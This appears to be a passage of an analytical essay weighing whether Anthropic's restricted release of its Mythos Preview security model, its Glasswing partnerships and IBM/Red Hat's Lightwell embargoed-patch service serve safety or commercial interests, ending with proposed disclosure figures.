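Withholding a new model also costs revenue. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. The company also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists problems with data retention on Fable among the reasons for slower third-quarter growth, so the monitoring that came with wider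 release may also have reduced sales.

In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's capabilities, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). A company that used danger mainly to attract investors would presumably stress it in a prospectus, but thezvi thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) gives more weight to the prospectus's warnings, which include a possible existential risk to society. Companies also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither reading is much evidence of why Anthropic restricted the model.

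Outside shareholders will have little power to make Anthropic sell more widely. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, while a separate trust can elect most of the board. The law requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose. This allows the founders to give up revenue for safety but doesn't oblige them to in any particular case.

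### Favour with governments

Anthropic had reason to want better relations with the US government in April, since the Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk. The newsletter The State of AI describes Mythos Preview and Glasswing as a way of courting the government. The White House held talks about access within two weeks of the announcement, and the NSA was reportedly using the model by then. Anthropic now sells Mythos 5.2 to public-sector security teams.

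Governments run many of the systems that most need protection, so Anthropic would have had to deal with them whatever its motives. If it was seeking favour, it had little success. The administration halted its models in June, and in September an appeals court upheld a supply-chain designation, according to Financial Express. Anthropic said in its prospectus that the conflict arose because it opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company that cared most about government business would probably have dropped those objections.

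### What partners gain

Glasswing's partners have their own commercial interests. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against attacks, so a head start on a new kind of attack can help them improve their products before competitors can respond. Palo Alto's warning in June that AI-driven exploits were months away was useful advice and also good for its business. Booz Allen, which reported large time savings with Mythos Preview, can offer clients faster reviews or keep the savings as profit.

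The firms given early access protect thousands of other organisations, which is a good reason to include them. But a competitor without the model may lose customers even if its engineers are better. Competitors also have commercial reasons to play down the model. Aisle and VulnCheck sell security products, so their evidence deserves the same scrutiny as partners' reports of success.

Two partners, Amazon and Google, own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models, Yeni Şafak reports. They and Microsoft also offered Mythos Preview through their cloud services, so all three could earn money when other partners used it to search for vulnerabilities. Google also has models that compete with Anthropic's. Many other organisations rely on the three companies' software and data centres, so leaving them out to avoid a conflict of interest would have made the programme much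 less useful. Anthropic could instead disclose such ties beside each partner's name.

### Lightwell

Companies can sell early access to fixes as well as to models. In May, Red Hat and its owner IBM announced Lightwell, a service that repairs open-source software for businesses, and committed $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to it. Customers pay an annual subscription. In July, IBM opened the basic version with more than 6,500 repaired and digitally signed components (IBM, 2026). A higher tier, Clearinghouse Premier, handles patches that are still under embargo.

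techpartner.news' *IBM and Red Hat launch Lightwell to automate open source vulnerability remediation* reports that the higher tier began with financial companies only and that IBM and Red Hat planned to add government, healthcare and telecommunications later. The early adopters named in ITPro's *IBM and Red Hat believe they have the answer* include Visa, Mastercard, Goldman Sachs and JPMorganChase, the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners.

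Lightwell has since found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities*. IBM and Red Hat named neither the libraries nor the flaws and gave no severity ratings, so outsiders can't judge how important the repairs were. Red Hat says it sends fixes back to the open-source projects where applicable, but clearinghouse customers are protected during the embargo, while everyone else has to wait for the project's public release.

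Besides giving customers an early warning, Lightwell rewrites each fix for the old library version they still run, so they don't have to upgrade first. Volunteers rarely have time for this work, and subscriptions can pay for it. Some delay before the public release is also normal, because maintainers need time to check a fix.

A private fix reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new. If a customer leaks the repaired library, attackers can study it while other users have no patch. The linux-distros mailing list reduces a similar risk by forbidding members to tell their customers about an embargoed flaw and limiting most embargoes to 14 days. Lightwell's subscription, by contrast, is worth more the longer other users have to wait. There is no evidence that IBM or Red Hat has delayed a public fix for this reason, but a published time limit would remove the temptation.

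Lightwell also benefits from Anthropic's publicity. IBM says on its product page that Mythos Preview found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software. That number is Anthropic's projection, and reviewers had confirmed far fewer.

### Judging motives and effects separately

A company's motives matter mainly for predicting what it will do when safety and profit conflict, for example when an important library has no paying users, or when a restricted product sells well after the reason for restricting it has gone. Firefox users are equally safe whether Anthropic gave Mozilla the model out of concern or for publicity, and a sincere developer can still do harm by sending a volunteer more reports than one person can handle.

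Anthropic's record on such choices is mixed. In July it let the public search source code for flaws, and it publishes a dashboard that shows how few of its reports have led to fixes. A company interested only in publicity would probably have done neither. But in April it announced thousands of serious flaws long before outsiders could check them, and most of the successes it publicises from its partners still can't be verified.

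Anthropic could let outsiders judge its motives by publishing its revenue from Mythos models and Claude Security, the credits each partner used, and what partners spent on all its products before and after joining. It could also state whether any sales contract promised early access. OpenAI could do the same for Daybreak. An auditor could check the figures and publish totals, so partners wouldn't have to reveal their own spending.

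The SEC's review of the share sale could help a little. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that SEC staff may ask a company to substantiate its business claims. Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November supplied most of the missing financial information, including $895.4 billion in contractual obligations. But the SEC's job is to inform investors, who have little need to know how many software libraries have been repaired.

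Judging the effects requires different figures. Each partner could report how many serious flaws it fixed, how long the fixes took to reach users, and how many of the flaws were in software used outside the company. For every flaw Lightwell repairs, IBM and Red Hat could publish the number of days between the fix for customers and the public fix.
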